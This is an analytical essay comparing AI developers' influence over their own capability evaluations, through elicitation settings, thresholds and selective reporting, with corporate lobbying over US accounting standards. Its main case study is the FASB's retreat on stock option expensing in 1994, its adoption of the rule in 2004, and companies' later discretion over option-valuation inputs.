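# AI developers as co-authors of their own evaluations: what lobbying over accounting standards shows

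## Who writes AI evaluations, who writes accounting standards, and what capture means

An AI evaluation is a procedure for measuring what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, to inform a decision such as whether to release the model, which safeguards to put around it, or whether a government should worry about it. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They write many of these evaluations themselves, pay for others, and revise the documents that set out what they must do after a bad result.

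Companies have held a similar position in accounting for decades. They report profits and debts under standards that a separate body writes, and they lobby that body over what the standards should require. Many comment letters, minutes and votes record this lobbying, and one can often tell from them when companies got a weaker measure and when they failed to. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a US government report on AI accountability, describes the checking of company accounts as an "obvious referent" for the checking of AI systems. One of the warmest endorsements it cites came from PwC, which audits company accounts and called financial reporting the "gold standard".

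### The anatomy of an evaluation

Before a developer can test whether its new model could break into computer networks without human help, somebody has to decide which threat matters. A petty criminal attacking a dentist's office calls for a different test from an intelligence service attacking a power grid, and the same model may look alarming on one test and harmless on the other.

The next step is to choose tasks that stand in for the threat, such as fifty practice networks with planted flaws. These tasks always leave out some part of the real threat. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, recall the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, although practising law is different from passing the exam. The people who write the tasks can also make the set easier or harder, or fill it with problems similar to those in the model's training data. If the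 developer has seen the items, the model may have learned the answers, even if nobody intended it to. A held-out test prevents this because the developer never sees its items.

Then the testers have to get the best performance they can from the model, which people in the field call elicitation. They choose the instructions, the software tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. These choices can change the result a lot. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^*k*, or about 65% for ten tries. Two teams can therefore test the same model correctly and report 10% and 65%, because one allowed a single try and the other allowed ten.

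The choice of scoring method creates a similar gap. If a model completes each of an attack's five stages 80% of the time, independently of the others, it scores 80% when each stage earns credit but only about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power) when only complete attacks do.

The score means little until someone compares it with a threshold. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards above 50%, the one-try score falls below the threshold and the ten-try score exceeds it. An author who sets the threshold after seeing the scores has largely chosen the result. What happens once a model crosses the threshold also depends on the policy, which can commit the company to hold back the model or only to have its managers consider the matter.

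Whether a developer wants a high score depends on the evaluation. On a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models, a high score sells the product, so the developer has every reason to work hard to get the model's best performance. On a test for dangerous skills, a high score brings delay and expense, so the developer is tempted to stop trying early. In both cases, the developer can affect the score through effort alone, without reporting a false number.

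Readers could correct for these choices if they knew about them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, dating from October 2023 to February 2025, on how fully each described its context, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports came from developers and outside organisations. They averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 on the access and resources the evaluators had, and 0.15 on how the evaluators got the job and who paid them. Only three reports scored above 0 on that last item, so readers of the other 17 could not have checked for a conflict of interest. A careful evaluation with a terse write-up would still score badly, because the scores cover only reporting.

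### What an accounting standard does

An accounting standard specifies what a company must count, when, and at what amount. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body, writes the standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator, recognises them as authoritative and keeps the legal power to write its own. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes standards for many other countries. According to the FASB's *Rules of Procedure*, its standards are meant to give investors and others who read accounts "decision-useful information".

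In *Thin Political Markets* (2015), the accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna gives the example of a buyer who pays $100,000 for a coffee shop with $75,000 of assets and $30,000 of debt. The shop is worth $45,000 on paper, so the buyer has paid a premium of $55,000, which accountants call goodwill. Under the American rule before 2001, the buyer spread goodwill as an expense over the years in which it expected the purchase to bring in revenue. Over ten years, that takes $5,500 a year off reported profit. Under the rule that replaced it, the buyer records an expense only when its managers judge that the goodwill has lost value. The choice of rule changes the buyer's reported profit but not its cash, because the buyer paid the full price on the day of the purchase.

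A change like that goes through public stages. The FASB's staff research a topic, the board discusses it in open meetings, and the members vote to publish an exposure draft, a proposed standard on which anyone may comment. The board invited comments on one set of proposed changes, *Codification Improvements* (2025), from 22 January until 22 April. Staff then summarise the letters, the board reconsiders the proposal in public, and a further vote makes it final. PwC's accounting podcast stresses how much the board relies on the feedback. According to the IFRS Foundation (2026), the IASB's parent body, IASB drafts usually stay open for 120 days and come with a written explanation of the board's reasons, and an amendment needs a supermajority. MyEducator's textbook chapter *Development of Accounting Standards* warns students that setting standards is far from serene and that "some people hate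 the FASB."

An accounting standard-setter moves no money, but people hate it partly because others base decisions on the numbers companies report under its rules. A bank may lend on condition that a company's debt stays at no more than three times its yearly profit. A company with $300 million of debt and $100 million of profit just meets that condition. If a new rule adds a $10 million expense on paper, the ratio rises to 3.3 and the company is in breach. (Some loan contracts avoid this by using the accounting rules in force at signing.) Managers' bonuses often depend on reported profit too. The effect on share prices is less clear. An investor who reads the notes to the accounts ought to see through a change of presentation, yet preparers, the companies that must produce the accounts, lobby as though investors will not. An evaluation score likewise affects much of what happens to a model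 without changing the model itself.

### Evaluations dressed as standards

In accounting, a standard setter first defines profit, companies then apply the definition, and auditors test whether they applied it properly. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI governance has skipped the first stage. In other technical fields, they write, evaluators test products against standards already agreed by a recognised body, whereas AI evaluations come before any agreed standard and then take its place in public debate. They call this the "standards metaphor": developers describe their own tests in language that suggests expert consensus and a fair procedure, so the tests appear to have a legitimacy that nobody has given them.

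AI developers can pick the tests that suit them, because new benchmarks appear constantly and experts agree on few of them. A developer who dislikes one benchmark can report another, while a company that dislikes the accounting rule for goodwill has to persuade the FASB to change it.

Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI systems "is in its infancy" and needs funding, and they read this as a case for delaying regulation. But in the words they quote, Amodei asks for money to make a testing regime effective, and he could also want that regime soon. They want agreed standards to come first, with the public represented in writing them, and they don't think that making evaluations look more like standards would cure the problem.

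### Expert input and capture

Critics fear capture, a term people use loosely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. They argue that anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule doesn't prove capture, since good rules benefit industries too.

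Scholars have readily accepted weak evidence of capture. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". The letter shows only that Olney, who had a stake in the outcome, expected the railroads to capture the commission, but generations of writers have quoted it as proof that they did.

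Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. The distinction matters for AI because an evaluation that a developer has weakened may still be better than none.

The hardest part is identifying the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, the Stigler Center's blog, suggests reading it from the statutes that legislators have passed. In accounting, the FASB's written purpose provides a reasonably good basis for judging a rule. AI evaluations seldom have a written purpose, and often the best available basis is what the developer said the test was for when introducing it.

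Expert input, by contrast, helps the rule-maker serve that purpose by supplying facts about what is practicable, what it costs and where the draft is wrong. But the same letter can be both expert input and capture. Imagine a 100-task test on which a model scores 60. Ten tasks have faults; five wrongly fail the model and five wrongly pass it, so 60 is also the true score. The developer reports only the five faults that lowered its model's score. Every report is accurate, and the test's owner is right to act on each, but the score rises to 65. No single exchange would look like capture to an observer, who could detect it only from the direction of many corrections. This is why "consistently or repeatedly" belongs in the definition.

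### The case for letting developers in

None of this shows that developers should be excluded, and *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes a strong case for involving them. Governments cannot easily hire the experts they need when a new AI PhD can earn $800,000, and a few generalists would not cover the range of AI uses anyway. The people who build and run AI systems know from experience how they fail and which remedies work. Companies that helped write a rule are also more likely to follow it in earnest instead of complying only formally.

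The argument can go further than they take it. Before release, only the developer has the model, so the developer decides whether outsiders may test it and whether they get a version with the safeguards switched off. The developer also knows which tools and instructions bring out the model's full ability. Outsiders without that knowledge will tend to underestimate what the model can do, which on a test for dangerous abilities makes it look safer than it is. Keeping developers at arm's length could thus make an evaluation more independent but less accurate.

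Mueller and Yoo insist on comparing real arrangements with one another rather than with an ideal. Ordinary regulation also suffers from lobbying; they cite a count in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. But they are defending standard-setting in open bodies where companies sit alongside academics and civil society, which is quite different from a developer writing its own test. They also concede that companies' superior knowledge is a risk as well as a benefit, because in a field this technical the other participants may not notice when a design choice serves the company that proposed it.

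### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

The classic account of why the other participants are so weak starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1965 explained why large groups often fail to act on a common interest. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, whether or not they contributed to it, so each member waits for someone else to act. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake overcomes this problem more easily.

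In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler used similar reasoning to argue that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. If a group wants a policy that harms everyone else by a small amount, each of the others loses too little to justify the effort of finding out and fighting it. ProMarket (2021) summarises the outcome as a contest between well-informed, organised producers and ignorant, unorganised consumers, which the producers are almost certain to win.

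Stigler overclaimed, as even a sympathetic reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later concedes. He admitted that his statistics on which American states licensed which occupations were patchy. But his finding about veterinarians has held up. They were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, so licensing came later where the people it hurt could organise.

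Ramanna thinks the problem in accounting is worse than the one Olson described, and calls accounting a "thin political market". His main example is the goodwill rule. On 31 May 2000 the FASB discussed the subject with Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and three large accounting firms at its offices in Norwalk, Connecticut. The banks earn fees from takeovers and disliked the yearly goodwill expense, which made acquirers look less profitable. They suggested that managers instead estimate periodically whether the goodwill had kept its value. In September Cisco, a frequent acquirer, lobbied for much the same, as did Merrill Lynch and a technology trade group. The idea appeared in a revised draft in February 2001 and in the final standard that June. Ramanna and a co-author, Ross Watts, later examined companies where a goodwill loss was very likely due and found that 31% recorded one. Managers were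 less likely to record a loss when it threatened the chief executive's bonus.

This case meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The purpose of the rule, the shift and the lobbying are all on record. But we cannot tell how the board would have decided if the bankers had not lobbied, and the 31% figure depends on the researchers' own view of when a loss was due.

Such a market is thin because the people who understand the issue have a financial stake in it and because the public is not watching. Ramanna estimates that only five to 50 people in the world are true experts on a given accounting issue. Regulators usually counter lobbyists by consulting disinterested experts, but here expertise comes from practice, and accounting professors do not run audits. Politicians and reporters defend the public's interest in a fight over health care, but they find no audience for goodwill accounting.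 Low turnout in recent consultations supports this. *FASB Weighs Feedback on Future Rulemaking Priorities* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports that the FASB's first broad consultation on its agenda since 2021 drew a little over 100 comment letters. The IFRS Foundation received 39 when it consulted on its procedures for setting accounting rules used across much of the world.

In this account, regulators can be captured without taking bribes. In the ProMarket interview *It's difficult to produce good policy in thin political markets*, Ramanna says that regulators who depend on industry for expertise come to share its ideas.

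### What the argument predicts

If this reasoning is right, the cases should show measured parties weakening a measure most easily when the losers are scattered and cannot see the loss. Measured parties should struggle when an organised group with its own money and experts opposes them, as Stigler's livestock farmers apparently did. They should also struggle when they disagree among themselves. Mueller and Yoo put some hope in such disagreement, because chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the firms that build on their models want different things.

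Lobbying pressure will probably fall more on a rule's technical details than on whether the rule exists. Stigler gives an example from the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks a payload of 14,000 pounds if they served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. The lower limit for competing trucks suggests that the rule protected railroads, although a weight limit by itself looks like a road-safety measure. In accounting, the equivalent detail would be a percentage, a definition or a manager's estimate, and in AI evaluations it would be an elicitation setting or a threshold.

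People paid by the party they check are unlikely to oppose it strongly. In 2001 Ernst & Young raised no objection to subjective goodwill estimates. Ramanna recounts that when the firm was sued years later over a client's accounts, its lawyers told the court that such estimates were "inherently judgmental". Outside evaluators of AI models probably face the same pressure when developers choose and pay them.

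The theories have trouble accounting for public attention. Ramanna expects it to protect the measure, because politicians and journalists start to watch. But preparers can also enlist politicians, as they did before the Senate's 1994 vote against a proposed rule on stock options. The cases will have to show which kind of attention helps. It would count against the whole argument if, for example, a standard setter with no organised ally held firm against a united industry, or a developer's involvement repeatedly made a danger test harder to pass.

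The comparison has limits. Accounting has a standard setter with a regulator behind it, whereas a frontier developer may write a test, run it on its own model and grade the results, and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still only a proposal. Accounts mostly describe things that have happened, but a danger test estimates what strangers might do with a model later, so there may be no eventual loss or bankruptcy to expose a bad number. An accounting rule still works after it is published, even if companies structure deals around it, but published test items can end up in training data and become useless, so openness does more harm in AI evaluation. Investors who distrust a company's accounts can sell their shares, while people harmed by a misjudged model may never have dealt with its developer. AI standards also have to keep pace with models that change in months. Finally, AI evaluation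 is only half thin. Benchmark scores make headlines, and many academics study how to test models, though few of them get the access that developers have. But the public takes little interest in the number of attempts behind a score, just as it takes little interest in accounting for goodwill.

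## Stock option expensing: blocked in 1994, adopted in 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares at a set price for some years. If the shares rise, the employee can buy them below the market price and keep the difference. If they fall, the employee lets the option lapse and loses nothing. Technology start-ups in particular have long paid people this way because options require no cash from the business.

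Accountants and companies disagreed about whether a company should deduct the value of employee stock options from its profit, as it deducts salaries. The FASB proposed requiring the deduction in 1993, dropped the proposal in December 1994 under pressure from companies and Congress, and adopted the requirement in December 2004 after another fight with some of the same opponents. The board wanted nearly the same rule both times, so the two episodes give some idea of what it takes for companies to block a rule.

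### What an option costs

The Accounting Principles Board, the FASB's predecessor, issued the old rule, APB 25, in 1972. The rule set the cost of an option at the share price on the grant date minus the price the employee would have to pay. Most companies made the two prices equal, so they recorded no expense for the options. The FASB's *Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (1995) describes a perverse effect of this rule. A company could end up recording an expense for options that employees could use only after meeting a sales target, but none for options without a target, which might well be worth more. Pay consultants told the FASB in 1992 that companies granted far fewer performance options for this reason.

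In its exposure draft of June 1993, the FASB proposed that companies estimate what an option was worth on the day they granted it. They would then spread that amount as an expense over the vesting period, the years an employee has to work before using the option. By then traders and pay consultants routinely valued options with a formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. For a share that pays no dividends, it is

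C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂), with d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the share price, K the price the employee will pay, T the number of years the option lasts and r the interest rate. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Volatility, σ, measures how widely the share price swings in a year.

Suppose S and K are both $100, the option lasts five years and the interest rate is 4%. At a volatility of 40%, d₁ is 0.67 and d₂ is −0.22, and the option is worth 100 × 0.749 − 81.87 × 0.412, or about $41. Volatility raises the value because the holder gains from large rises in the share price without bearing the full loss from large falls. Even at zero volatility the option is worth $18, because the holder can wait five years to pay the $100, and about $82 in the bank today would grow to cover it.

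| Method | One option | One million options |
|---|---|---|
| APB 25 | $0 | $0 |
| Black-Scholes, volatility 0% | $18 | $18 million |
| Black-Scholes, volatility 30% | $34 | $34 million |
| Black-Scholes, volatility 40% | $41 | $41 million |

Anyone can look up the share price and the interest rate, but the company has to estimate the volatility and how long employees will hold their options, since most use them well before they expire. If it assumes four years instead of five, the option's estimated value falls from $41 to $37.

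### The retreat of 1994

Opponents organised before the FASB had published a draft. On 17 February 1993 the six largest audit firms (Arthur Andersen, Ernst & Young, Coopers & Lybrand, KPMG Peat Marwick, Deloitte & Touche and Price Waterhouse, 1993) wrote jointly to Dennis Beresford, the board's chairman. They urged the FASB to keep the old rule and ask only for fuller notes to the accounts, endorsing a proposal that a coalition had sent the same day. The proposal's signatories included Apple, General Electric and AT&T, but also the public pension funds of California and New York City and dozens of union funds, which are the kind of investor the FASB writes its standards for.

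In return, under the coalition's plan, companies would publish a table for these investors showing the estimated value, including a Black-Scholes figure, of the options given to the chief executive and each of the next four best-paid officers. In its letter, the coalition identified this table as the part investors particularly wanted. They seem to have cared more about seeing what executives earned than about where the cost appeared. So the one organised group with the money and expertise to oppose the preparers had made a deal with them.

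Congress quickly joined the opposition. In May 1993 Anna Eshoo, who represented Silicon Valley in the House, introduced a resolution against expensing, and ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.98* (1993) lists 84 co-sponsors. In June Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut introduced a bill that would have forbidden the SEC to "require or permit" any expense for employee options. Beresford, replying for the FASB (1993), gave the example of a company that put up a building and paid for everything in options. Under the bill, the building's recorded cost would include the options used to buy bricks but not those used to pay an architect who was an employee.

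The board had little support at a Senate subcommittee hearing in October, where senators of both parties opposed its draft (Senate Banking Committee, *Employee Stock Options*, 1994). Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican and former economics professor, called it "a stupid proposal". Richard Shelby, then an Alabama Democrat, thought the FASB was "turning anti-business". Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, objected to pursuing "an abstract accounting theory at the expense of California business". Several added that Congress should not write accounting rules, but that they would reluctantly do so if they had to.

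Lieberman also attacked the board's procedure. At the hearing, the FASB's vice chairman, James Leisenring, had said that the board had already decided that companies should record options as a cost, although the public still had until 31 December to comment on that question. Lieberman's office called the process a "sham" in a press release, *Senator Lieberman Calls For SEC Action On Stock Options* (1993). The charge had some merit. By the FASB's own account, its members had voted unanimously that options are a cost every time the question had come up since the 1980s, so a letter disputing the principle had little chance of changing their minds. But the board was still open to argument about how to measure the cost, and it ran a field test in which, as it told a correspondent in March 1994, more than 25 companies took part. A standard setter also needs to form a view before it can write a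 draft for public comment.

The draft drew 1,786 comment letters, about 1,000 of them form letters, and the vast majority objected. In March 1994 the board heard from 73 organisations over six days of public hearings. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* reproduces a memo that employees in Silicon Valley received about a rally on 25 March. The memo blamed "7 FASB Bureaucrats" for a plan that would eliminate stock options for ordinary staff.

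On 3 May the Senate voted 94 to 2 for a resolution by Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who favoured expensing, that Congress should not impair the FASB's objectivity "by legislating accounting rules" (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*, 1994). It then voted 88 to 9 for Lieberman's resolution that the FASB should not change the treatment of stock options "at this time" (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*, 1994). At least 82 senators must have voted for both resolutions, neither of which had legal force. All nine votes against Lieberman's came from Democrats.

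In 2003 Beresford told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that the vote was "a warning shot" and that a Lieberman bill worried the board more. The bill would have made the SEC redo the whole standard-setting process, which Beresford thought would have put the FASB out of business. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported the board but then advised it not to risk its future over stock options. He later called this advice "the biggest mistake I made" in eight years at the agency. The FASB backed down in December 1994.

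The standard FASB issued in October 1995 encouraged companies to record the fair value of options as an expense, but let them keep using APB 25 if they showed in a note what their profit would have been under the fair-value method. The vote was 5 to 2, with Leisenring against. According to the pay consultancy FW Cook, that was the smallest majority that could pass the standard.

In its written reasons, the FASB said it still believed that expensing would make accounts more faithful and that disclosure was not an adequate substitute. It had chosen disclosure "to bring closure to the divisive debate", because the fight had come to threaten private standard setting. Unlike in the goodwill case, the board itself said that pressure had led it to adopt a rule it thought worse, so the case passes Carpenter and Moss's test for capture more easily than almost any other. The capture was weak, though,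 because investors got figures in the notes that they had not had before.

In April 1995, 400 companies petitioned against even the note, according to *Companies Protest FASB Stock Option Proposal* (1995), a news item from NCEO, an employee-ownership group. They argued that no acceptable formula existed for valuing the options and that disclosure could harm them competitively. Two years earlier, the business coalition had offered to disclose a Black-Scholes figure in the notes instead of expensing the options. The 400 may not have been the same companies, but the FASB could hardly have relied on that offer to settle the dispute.

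The SEC Historical Society says that only "a few" companies accepted the encouragement to expense options, and researchers who later went through the notes found that almost every company still used APB 25. A company that expensed its options when its competitors did not would have looked less profitable than they did, even if they all paid their staff in the same way.

### Enron and the House bill of 2004

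Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in late 2001, and other accounting scandals followed. Many people blamed stock options for tempting managers to push up the share price by any means. Enron's top 29 executives had made more than $1.1 billion from options in the three years before its bankruptcy, according to senators quoted in *CFO* in July 2004. The same senators said Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, had told them at a hearing that the 1994 retreat let companies like Enron inflate their reported profits.

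Companies now began to expense options by choice, to show investors that they had nothing to hide. By the summer of 2003 nearly 300 had done so or promised to, including Microsoft. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members had signed the 1993 letter, dropped its opposition, and so did large accounting firms such as Ernst & Young. In February 2004 the IASB issued a standard requiring companies that followed its rules to expense options. The FASB published its own new draft on 31 March. By then the FASB also had a steadier income, because a 2002 law had replaced voluntary donations from companies and audit firms with compulsory fees.

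The comment letters had changed too. Most were again form letters, but PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on pensions, reported that fewer than half of the writers who addressed whether options were a cost denied that they were. In 1993 the vast majority had opposed recording a cost for options.

On 20 July 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill to restrict the new rule, according to IAS Plus' *US House overwhelmingly approves stock options legislation* (2004) and NCEO's *House Votes to Block Options Expensing; FASB Says Delay Possible* (2004). The U.S. Congress' *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* required companies to expense only the options they gave to the chief executive and the next four highest-paid officers. If a company used a pricing model, "the assumed volatility of the underlying stock shall be zero". The bill exempted newly listed companies for three years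 and some small companies entirely. The SEC could not recognise any expensing standard until two government departments had studied its effect on the economy. A closing section stated that nothing in the act limited the authority of accounting standard setters.

The House bill would have greatly reduced the reported expense. According to Desai, Li and Zhang in *The Role of Accounting in the Use of Employee Options*, almost 90% of all employee options go to people below executive rank. Suppose a company grants one million of the options in the example, a tenth of them to its top five executives. Under the FASB's draft, at 40% volatility, the cost would be $41 million. Under the House bill, it would be $1.8 million (100,000 options at $18), and the company could still describe that figure as "fair value".

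Supporters had a better case than this comparison suggests. One called the bill "a significant compromise" in the Congressional Record because it dealt with executives' pay and left ordinary employees' options alone. The bill also required companies to replace their estimate with the actual gain when an executive exercised an option, and to reverse the expense if the option lapsed. CEASA, an accounting research centre at Columbia Business School, favoured this kind of correction because it makes up for an initial estimate that was too low. Zero volatility also had a precedent in the FASB's own 1995 standard, which let private companies leave volatility out because an unlisted share has no market price to track. But members of the House were applying the exception to listed companies, whose volatility anyone can calculate from past share prices.

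The Senate then referred the bill to its Banking Committee on 7 September 2004, according to the U.S. Congress' official text. The committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, had thought the FASB anti-business in 1993, before he became a Republican. But a year before the House vote, he had said that lawmakers should not interfere with the board and had refused a hearing to an earlier bill that would have frozen its work on options for three years. The 2004 bill went no further either. In 1994 Lieberman had avoided a hostile chairman by attaching the resolution to another bill on the Senate floor.

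The board also had open support in the Senate this time. On the day of the House vote, Levin, Richard Durbin, Peter Fitzgerald and John McCain introduced a resolution to protect the board (Accounting Today, *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate*, 2004). McCain had voted for Lieberman's resolution in 1994, as had every other Republican senator who voted. The SEC also stayed firm, and its chairman, William Donaldson, had told opponents in 2003 that "we have crossed the Rubicon".

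Too much had changed since 1994 to say which change decided the matter. Investors and some of the large audit firms had switched sides, preparers had become divided, the SEC held its position and a committee chairman blocked the bill. Most of this fits what Olson's reasoning would predict. Public attention is harder to reconcile with it, because attention was high both times. In 1994 voters heard that expensing would destroy jobs in Silicon Valley, but by 2004 they had seen Enron's employees lose their jobs. Attention helped whichever side had the more persuasive story, and the board did not have one until Enron collapsed.

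The FASB issued the final standard, FAS 123-R, in December 2004. Companies had to estimate the fair value of every employee option at grant, using Black-Scholes or a similar model, and record it as an expense over the vesting period. The SEC postponed the start by several months, so most listed companies first applied the rule in the first quarter of 2006.

### Inputs that companies chose for themselves

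Opponents had failed to stop companies being required to record the cost of options, but each company still chose some of the numbers used to calculate it. Researchers could study how companies would use this freedom because, from 1996, every listed company that stayed on APB 25 had to publish in its notes an estimate of its options' value and the inputs behind it. Anyone could compare those inputs with the evidence.

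For *Do Firms Understate Stock Option-Based Compensation Expense Disclosed under SFAS 123?*, Aboody, Barth and Kasznik (2006) collected these notes by hand from 3,368 yearly reports, covering 887 companies from 1996 to 2001. They recalculated each option's value with inputs they derived from the standard's guidance. The companies' figures were lower than the recalculated ones in 58% of cases, and about 5.5% lower on average. The gap was wider at companies that granted more options and at companies whose shareholders had weaker rights.

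The average is weaker evidence than the differences between inputs. The companies' volatility assumptions averaged 37.0%, almost exactly the historical figure of 36.9%, and the researchers had to build their benchmark for the option's life partly from the companies' own assumptions. But companies with more reason to understate the cost assumed shorter lives and, less markedly, lower volatility. They did not assume lower interest rates, which any reader can check against published government bond yields.

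Bartov, Mohanram and Nissim (2007), in *Managerial Discretion and the Economic Determinants of the Disclosed Volatility Parameter*, found a subtler method in 9,185 annual reports from 2,215 companies between 1996 and 2004. A company can estimate the future volatility of its shares from their past movements. If options on the shares are traded, it can also use the option prices to calculate the volatility that traders expect, called implied volatility. Under the standard, companies were to start with past volatility and adjust for anything that made it a poor guide to the future.

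Companies gave more weight to whichever was lower, historical or implied volatility. A rise of ten percentage points in implied volatility was associated with a rise of about five points in the company's own assumption when implied volatility was the lower of the two, but less than half a point when it was the higher. The weight on historical volatility was 0.718 when it was the lower number and 0.230 when it was the higher. Each choice would look reasonable to an auditor, since both numbers are respectable evidence. As with the developer's one-sided fault reports, the bias becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of these choices.

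The pattern may have innocent explanations. An unusually high volatility figure may be less reliable, so a careful company would give it less weight. Bartov and colleagues compared the assumptions with how much the shares later moved and concluded that unreliability accounted for only part of the pattern. The FASB had also told companies that if several estimates were equally good, they could use the low end of the range. In one of its illustrations, a company expects volatility of 24% to 32% and uses 24%. In the five-year example above, that choice lowers the cost of an option from $35 to $30 without breaking any rule. But this permission applied to every company, and the tilt toward low figures was stronger where managers had more to gain from them and fewer people watching.

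Other researchers got more mixed results. Hodder, Mayew and colleagues (2006), in *Employee Stock Option Fair-Value Estimates*, agreed that companies used a lot of discretion and that this materially changed the values, but found that a large proportion used it to raise their estimates. Chaigneau, Le Maux and Noël, in *Excessive Discretion or Information Transmission?*, found that a substantial minority of companies reported inputs outside any range that public data would justify. Those inputs still helped to predict later outcomes, so some managers were apparently using real knowledge to set them.

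The studies suggest moderate bias at companies with strong motives, rather than widespread dishonesty. They also suggest that companies shaded the inputs outsiders could not easily check. The volatility studies mostly cover years when companies reported the estimated cost of options only in a note. Bartov and colleagues expected more shading once that cost reduced reported profit, because the new standard told companies to consider implied volatility but still let them decide how much weight to give it.

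### Vesting early to avoid the charge

Many companies had an easier way to avoid the new rule than biasing an estimate. FAS 123-R applied to options that had not yet vested when it took effect, including those granted years before, but not to options that had already vested. A company could therefore make its employees' options vest before the deadline and never deduct the remaining cost from its reported profit.

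If a company granted one million of the $41 options at the end of 2003, to vest over three years, and spread the cost evenly, it would have to record an expense of about $14 million in 2006. If it accelerated the vesting in 2005, it would record none that year. Companies had the most reason to do this with "underwater" options, those whose exercise price was above the current share price. APB 25, which still applied in 2005, required no expense for accelerating them, while the new rule would have required one based on their original grant-date value. Companies also argued, with some justification, that recording an expense for options that employees were unlikely to exercise would mislead investors.

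Choudhary, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam (2009), in *Accelerated Vesting of Employee Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R*, studied which companies accelerated vesting. According to their 2008 summary, they compared 354 companies that announced an acceleration between March 2004 and November 2005 with 665 others. Acceleration raised earnings by 4% at the median company but by 23% on average, so a minority gained a great deal. Companies were more likely to accelerate if they had many underwater options or if their top five executives held a large share of the options. They were less likely to if pension funds or other large investors owned much of the stock.

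In their 2006 draft, the three found little support for two other possible reasons, a need for cash and a wish to keep employees from leaving. Some boards were open about the motive. One small Californian bank told the SEC that acceleration served shareholders because of its "positive impact on the earnings of the Company". Shareholders seem to have disagreed, since share prices fell by about 1% on average over the five days around an announcement. The fall may partly reflect what investors inferred about the managers, but it doesn't suggest that the higher future profits misled them.

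Companies avoided billions of dollars in expense by moving up the dates on which their options vested, though estimates of the total vary. Balsam, Reitenga and Yin (2008), in *Option Acceleration in Response to SFAS No. 123(R)*, found 958 companies that had done this by the end of February 2006. They avoided an average of $11.3 million each before tax, which would total nearly $11 billion. NCEO's *887 Companies Accelerated Options Vesting* (2006) cites an analyst's estimate of only about $6 billion for 887 companies.

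Accelerating the options also affected how managers ran their companies. An executive whose options vest in three years has a reason to care about the share price in three years, and acceleration removed that reason. Ladika and Sautner (2014), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, examined more than 700 companies that had accelerated executives' options and found that the executives then cut investment. The companies had accelerated the options to improve their reported earnings, and doing so apparently reduced their investment.

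### How the opponents' arguments held up

Gramm made the most interesting objection in principle at the 1993 hearing. A company pays out no money when it grants an option. The cost falls on existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company, and the accounts already showed this in the figure for profit per share. On this view, an expense would charge shareholders twice for the same thing. However, paying a supplier in shares also uses no cash and leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Accountants have always recorded those supplies as a cost, so Gramm would have needed a reason to treat employees' work differently.

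The argument that employee options could not be valued accurately has held up better. Bill Bradley, a New Jersey Democrat, told the same hearing that the FASB was applying formulas for traded options to options that employees cannot sell and cannot exercise until they vest. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeated in 2004 that no reliable formula existed, and added that Enron had shown the danger of letting managers estimate fair values. Later research partly supports Bradley. *Estimation of Employee Stock Option Exercise Rates and Firm Cost* draws on 1.4 million grants to 562,311 employees at 87 companies, and concludes that the true value can differ substantially from the usual adjusted Black-Scholes figure.

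But the old rule also amounted to an estimate, of zero. If the option in the example is really worth $30, a company that reports $41 is wrong by $11, and a company that reports $0 is wrong by $30. A positive estimate is closer than zero as long as it is less than twice the true value, and none of the studies above found that estimates were typically near that limit. Cato's worry about managers was justified, as the evidence on volatility and option lives shows, but it is a reason to set tighter rules for the inputs. The House bill did fix one input, but it fixed volatility at zero, a level no listed share has ever had.

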